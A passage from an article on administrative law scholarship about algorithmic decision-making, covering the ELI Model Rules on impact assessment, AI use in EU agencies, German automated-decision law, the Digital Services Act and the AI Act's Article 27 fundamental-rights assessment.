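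In *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, a presentation for a European Commission webinar, Schneider (2022) stressed that the assessment was not a licensing procedure and set no substantial permit requirements for private AI. He said it aimed to balance the spread of AI in administration with risk management, and admitted that managing risk means "some degree of bureaucracy". The European Law Institute's webinar slides on the Model Rules (2022) had made the same points two months earlier in reply to common questions.

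This choice changes the arrangement Schneider described in 1991, in which a public authority checked the developer's facts. Under the ELI Model Rules, the authority promotes, assesses and decides on the project.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

An authority that wants a system is unlikely to look hard for reasons against it. Merli conceded that the normal procedure is mere self-monitoring, but pointed to the experts and the public consultation for high-risk systems. He added that the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, mostly relied on providers to assess their own systems, even high-risk ones.

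His reply is incomplete because, unless the legislature has listed a system as always high risk, the authority's own report determines whether the experts and the public are involved (Article 9). An official who wants to avoid an audit can call the risk "substantial" rather than high. The supervisory authority receives the report and can object to an improper assessment, but it would have to notice the problem among all the other reports. Letting the supervisory authority set the risk level would be a simple remedy.

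Administrators may have the opposite worry, that the rules require too much work. The drafters tried to limit the work by exempting harmless systems and requiring audits and consultations only for high-risk ones. Authorities may also reuse parts of other assessments, such as the one that EU data protection law requires (Article 3). Merli explained that the multiple-choice test was meant to prevent a problem in Austrian environmental law, where the preliminary check often becomes so elaborate that it anticipates the assessment itself. The public register should also save work, because authorities can learn from one another's reports. These precautions are sensible, but the team did not estimate how much time or money an assessment would take, and a small town may have no one who can answer the technical questions.

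The drafters left Annexes 1 and 2 blank because they considered the choice of systems political. They did suggest facial recognition, some predictive policing and decisions on social security eligibility for Annex 1, and common chatbots and spell-checkers for Annex 2. They also left the scoring incomplete, saying they lacked the technical expertise and political legitimacy to weight the questions. Merli saw the blanks as an advantage because legislatures could fill them gradually as they gained experience and take account of local concerns.

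The drafters were right that a private association should not decide such matters for a parliament, but the strictness of the rules depends almost entirely on what the drafters left open. A government could list its fraud-scoring system in Annex 2, or set the threshold so high that hardly any system reached it, and still say it had adopted the ELI Model Rules.

Secrecy could also remove the most useful parts of the published report. According to Merli, Article 8 favours transparency in principle, although the balancing can go the other way. The supervisory authority always receives the full version, the experts can examine the source code, and members of the public can request the unedited report under freedom of information law. These safeguards protect against a cover-up better than they support public debate. The city initially decides what to black out, and it may have an interest in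 hiding embarrassing findings. The drafters' commentary suggests that the supervisory authority could decide on access to the code and training data instead, which would be safer.

The drafters thought that a specialised authority was better placed than the courts to receive complaints in such a technical field, and kept the courts as a second step. Courts can already annul unlawful decisions, but they hear a case only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and a claimant may never learn that a score prompted the investigators' visit. Courts in some countries may also lack the power to examine how an authority arrived at a policy. In Poland, for instance, they might be able to review only what the supervisory authority decided.

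The courts have a modest role under the rules. They can decide whether the city carried out a proper assessment, and the commentary would allow them to overlook minor procedural errors that did not affect the outcome. Section 46 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act contains a similar rule. A claimant who argues that the city should not be scoring her at all has to rely on other law or on politics.

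Dollinger's thesis, which the Freiburg law faculty accepted in the winter of 2022/23, compares the ELI Model Rules with EU data protection law and the draft AI Act, and also draws on Canada's directive and a bill in the American state of Washington. He criticised the rules as inflexible about who has to carry out the assessment, and listed ineffectiveness and bureaucracy among the general risks of impact assessments. His overall view was favourable. He found that EU law did not sufficiently guarantee transparency and public participation, and would still not do so with the extensions the Commission had proposed.

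Dollinger had helped to write the rules, Schneider supervised his thesis, and it appeared in a series that Schneider co-edits. Dollinger warned readers that he might lack some neutrality on this point.

### Who could adopt the rules

The rules bind nobody until a legislature enacts them. The EU could impose them on its own institutions, but the reporters left open whether it has the power to impose them on national authorities. If it does, the project team wanted them to apply throughout the EU. If it does not, the team recommended adding clauses to the AI Act that would let member states introduce such assessments themselves. Dollinger reached the same conclusion and wanted similar clauses in data protection law.

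Since 2022, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has required a data protection impact assessment for data-driven technology in its administration, or a technology assessment if the system processes no personal data. Dollinger welcomed the law but noted that it does not specify how to carry out the technology assessment, a question that most articles of the ELI Model Rules address.

The European Law Institute offers a Polish translation of the rules. Its project page does not name any legislature or authority that has adopted them.

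## Automated public decisions and AI law after 2022

While working on the ELI Model Rules, Schneider also studied how the EU's own offices use software. He was a principal investigator of INDIGO ("Information in the EU's Digitised Governance"), a research project that ran from 2020 to 2024, according to the University of Freiburg. He coordinated it with Herwig Hofmann and Oriol Mir, who had both helped write the ReNEUAL Model Rules. In *Digital Administration*, Hofmann, Mir and Schneider asked whether those rules still suffice when software gathers evidence or helps draft decisions. The paper appeared in 2022 in a book honouring Jacques Ziller, ReNEUAL's third coordinator.

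### Four offices and their tools

Nobody seemed to have published a survey of AI in the EU's institutions, and the Commission department that drafted the AI Act did not know which systems the EU was using. Mir's group at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona did most of the research. After repeated requests, the group interviewed officials from the Commission's agriculture department and three EU agencies between July and December 2021.

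The agriculture department was testing satellite checks on farm subsidies. Member states had to inspect five per cent of subsidised crops on the ground. The new system uses machine learning to recognise crops in satellite images, so it can monitor every field. It raises an alert when a farmer may have broken the rules, and an official then examines the images or visits the field before anyone refuses a subsidy or demands it back. A Commission regulation of 2018 allowed satellite monitoring but did not mention AI.

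The European Food Safety Authority reviews the scientific literature before it gives an opinion on a substance. Its software screens titles and abstracts, typically cutting several thousand papers to a few hundred, and replaces one of the two experts who would normally do this. The experts disclose its use in their report. A human still writes the opinion, but may never see an important study that the software discarded.

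The EU's trademark office registers about 135,000 trademarks a year. When a company opposes a new trademark, officials have to compare the goods and services the two marks cover, and a single mark can cover up to two thousand. A tool uses earlier decisions to suggest how to resolve each comparison and supplies the reasons given in them. Unusually, the office builds such tools itself.

Outside contractors built the systems that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, uses to match travellers' faces and fingerprints against stored records. One contract, for a new entry and exit system and a shared matching service, was worth 302 million euros. The contractors treat their training data as a business secret, so the agency does not know which data they used or whether the data were biased by race or gender. The agency tests the finished systems, and EU law limits their error rates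 and requires performance checks at least monthly, but a system can perform well on average and still perform poorly for one group.

Hofmann and colleagues compared these systems with ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors from visa-free countries. ETIAS uses fixed rules. If no check produces a match, such as a passport on a list of stolen documents, the computer grants the authorisation. If there is a match, the EU border agency Frontex verifies it, and an official in a member state makes the decision and gives reasons. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a simple program of this kind will often be preferable to an opaque one, because the legislature has already settled what can lead to a refusal.

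Four offices are a small sample, and the officials were describing their own systems. The claim that eu-LISA's software outperforms the most experienced border guards, for example, needs independent evidence. The interviews are more useful for showing gaps in the rules. The researchers found no specific rules or internal guidelines that required an impact assessment before an office introduced a system, set conditions for contractors or dealt with automation bias, the tendency of staff to trust a computer too much.

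### What the three professors wanted to change

Hofmann, Mir and Schneider thought the traditional rights of good administration already gave considerable protection. A farmer who gets a hearing can point out that the satellite system mistook one crop for another. A company that loses a trademark dispute receives reasons it can challenge. They acknowledged that these rights work best for individual decisions that harm the person they are addressed to. When software drops a study from a food safety review, nobody receives a decision, although a public consultation may reveal the omission.

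They therefore proposed to keep the Model Rules and amend them. Their suggestions were preliminary, and they left several questions to the rest of the project.

Under Article III-10, the authority must investigate carefully, even if it has bought the software from a contractor. The paper suggested adding a sentence from section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act that requires an authority using automated equipment to consider facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would not pick up. For example, if a grant application form has no field for a parent's recent redundancy, but the student reports it and it affects the grant, the authority must consider it.

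Schneider wrote the commentary on section 24 in the work he edits with Friedrich Schoch. He treated the sentence there as a clarification, because the general duty to investigate already covers such facts. The INDIGO paper also described the sentence as a clarification, but one that was useful as a reminder to officials.

**Reliance on data (Articles VI-20 and VI-21).** The drafters had required authorities to check shared data themselves rather than trust one another blindly. The paper suggested that these articles could also help prevent staff from trusting an algorithm blindly or ignoring a good one. It also proposed refining the data quality standards in Article VI-10 and explicitly requiring interoperability, the ability of databases to work together.

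**Rules written in code (Article II-1).** Programmers who decide what counts as a suspicious field can affect as many farmers as a regulation does. The three therefore considered extending Book II's impact assessment and public participation to procedural rules that programmers later turn into software. They discussed a threshold, such as whether the automation affects fundamental rights, so that authorities would not need a full procedure for every small update.

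**Hearings and reasons (Articles III-23 to III-25 and III-29).** People who struggle with computers may need extra safeguards in an online hearing. Giving reasons is harder, because nobody can fully explain the results of some AI systems. The paper called for more specific rules but warned that too much red tape at this stage could block digital administration and discourage European innovation. Its compromise was the regulatory sandbox, in which an authority tests a system within set limits and must monitor it and correct bad results.

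Article III-29 requires an authority to disclose the reasoning it actually followed. The paper was therefore too lenient in finding no problem with software that offers trademark officials reasons from similar cases. An official who accepts the suggested answer and pastes in the suggested reasons may not have followed any reasoning, and the company cannot tell. If the trademark office had to disclose that it used the tool, as the food safety experts do, the company would at least know what to ask.

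### German law on automated decisions

The sentence in section 24 dates from a 2017 German reform that first allowed fully automated administrative decisions. Schneider and Franka Enderlein wrote about the subject in their 2023 article *Automated Decision-Making Systems in National Administrative Law*.

The central provision is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may leave a decision entirely to a machine only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An authority has discretion when the law gives it a choice, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. It has a margin of appreciation when the courts only partly review its judgement, as with an exam grade. Lexmea's online copy of the act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, shows that both conditions still applied in 2026.

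Authorities have made little use of the section. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) names only the notices for the public broadcasting fee and vehicle registration as practical examples. Tax offices, which have their own code, have more freedom and may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. A computer picks out unusual returns by secret criteria, staff check others at random, and taxpayers can use a special field on the form to ask for a human to review theirs.

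Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 goes further, giving officials more room to automate by dropping both conditions of section 35a. Authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. Unlike the federal section, the Act also guarantees that anyone facing a fully automated procedure can get advice and a hearing without using a computer.

The limit that section 35a sets on automation also fits some decisions poorly. Some involve no discretion but depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest", which a program cannot easily determine. In other cases the law formally grants discretion, but the facts leave only one lawful outcome. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reported that automation may then be lawful. If an authority automates a decision without the necessary legal basis, the decision is unlawful but usually not void, and section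 46 may even prevent its annulment.

The larger gap concerns software that only advises officials. Section 35a does not apply if an official makes the final decision, even if the official routinely follows the software's advice. German law places few restrictions on such tools, and authorities already use them widely. The migration office has used software since 2017 to analyse asylum seekers' speech and help determine where they come from, and police in some states use software to predict where crimes will happen.

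Data protection law may partly fill this gap. In December 2023, after Schneider and Enderlein's article, the Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German company that rates creditworthiness. It held that the company's score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if a bank relies on it heavily when refusing a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a city that sends investigators to every household with a high fraud score, if a visit affects the household seriously enough. But the household would have to prove how much the officials relied on the score, which may be difficult, according to a commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer.

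Since 1976, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, and in some cases leave out the reasons. One commentary already calls the exception to the duty to give reasons dead law. The German legislature could repeal both exceptions, since software that can issue thousands of decisions can also invite the people affected to comment first.

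### The Council of Europe and the Digital Services Act

In 2022 and 2023 Schneider represented the European Law Institute in a Council of Europe working group on administration and artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. The group helped revise *The Administration and You*, a handbook on the principles that govern dealings between individuals and public authorities. The new edition, published in 2024, takes account of algorithms. The handbook is guidance and creates no new rights, but it covers countries that EU legislation does not.

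He also returned to digital platforms in a 2023 research paper with Kester Siegrist and Simon Oles, *Collaborative Governance of the EU Digital Single Market established by the Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act regulates how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and complaints from users. "Collaborative governance" here means that EU and national authorities share enforcement. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, leaves enforcement almost entirely to the European Commission.

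The Commission and national authorities divide enforcement by company size and type of duty. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and only the Commission enforces these duties. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the country where they are based. National authorities supervise smaller services. Each country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinators meet in a European board.

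Suppose a woman in Vienna complains about a medium-sized online marketplace based in Dublin. The Austrian coordinator receives her complaint and can pass it to its Irish counterpart, which has the power to act. If the Austrian coordinator suspects a breach that affects users in Austria, it can ask the Irish coordinator to investigate, and the Irish coordinator must normally reply within two months. If it doesn't reply, or the board disagrees with its reply, the board can refer the matter to the Commission.

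This arrangement keeps a slow or lenient national authority from having the final say. It also creates the kind of composite procedure that ReNEUAL had tried to regulate. The woman in Vienna deals with one authority, but only another, which follows Irish procedural law, can decide her case.

### The AI Act's own impact assessment

Hofmann and colleagues had criticised the draft AI Act for regulating companies and public authorities together. They thought rules on AI in public decisions belonged in a general EU law on administrative procedure. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 without such a law, but Article 27 is aimed mainly at the public sector. It requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems.

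The assessment describes how and for how long the organisation will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could result, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The organisation then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. If it has already covered some of these points in a data protection impact assessment, it only has to add the rest.

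| | ELI Model Rules | Article 27 and related provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any software that makes or supports a public authority's decision, if the legislature lists it or a preliminary check shows a substantial risk | AI in listed areas such as benefits, education, policing and migration, but not critical infrastructure; also private credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance |
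| Outside experts | Independent audit if the risk is high | Optional |
| Public consultation | At least 30 days if the risk is high | Optional |
| Publication | Screening answers and report, without the secret parts | Public bodies enter a summary in an EU database; the police, migration and border authorities do not publish one |
| Remedies | Complaint to a supervisory authority, then court; a missing or improper assessment is a ground for challenging a decision | Complaint to the market surveillance authority; a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions |

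The city in the ELI fraud-score example would probably fall under Article 27, because the act treats AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. The city could complete the assessment without consulting any claimants. The act's preamble suggests involving affected groups and independent experts, but does not require this. If city staff had written the score as a simple formula, the act would generally not apply, but the ELI Model Rules would.

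The ELI Model Rules are clearly stricter than the AI Act on participation and publicity, and they require an assessment of more than fundamental rights. But the AI Act is binding law and regulates the product, so the company selling the fraud score has to meet requirements on training data, accuracy and human oversight. The ELI rules regulate only the assessment. A legislature could combine the two by adding the ELI's audit and consultation to Article 27 of the AI Act for public authorities.

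The duty does not apply yet. The original date was August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted amendments in June and the Council gave its final approval that month, as reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026). The amending regulation moved the deadline for most systems in the listed high-risk areas to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Article 27 sets out one of the duties for these systems, so it should apply from the same day. The act as a whole will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025, updated October 2026).

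The 2024 text of the act gave older systems more time to comply. It gave public authorities until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use, and set a deadline of the end of 2030 for the EU's large border databases. Hofmann and colleagues had objected to a draft clause that exempted many of these databases, so the final text partly met their criticism.

The delay has not satisfied critics who consider the act too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only postponed the problem. The delay also leaves people whose benefits depend on a risk score less protected, because an authority can introduce a new system in the meantime without an Article 27 assessment.

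### ReNEUAL revises its rules

The INDIGO paper had called the original Model Rules a promising start for a "ReNEUAL 2.0" and recommended adapting them. In 2024 the network's steering committee agreed to revise the rules. It worked on the text with other members, held several workshops and finished in 2026. The result, *2026 Revisions for Automated Procedures*, is based on the 2015 English version.

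The revision deals with the challenges that automated data processing poses to good administration. The network expressly counts AI as only one form of such processing, so the revision also covers simple programs with fixed rules, such as ETIAS. A traveller whose passport number wrongly appears on a list of stolen documents needs a hearing and a correction, whether or not the program that found the match used AI.
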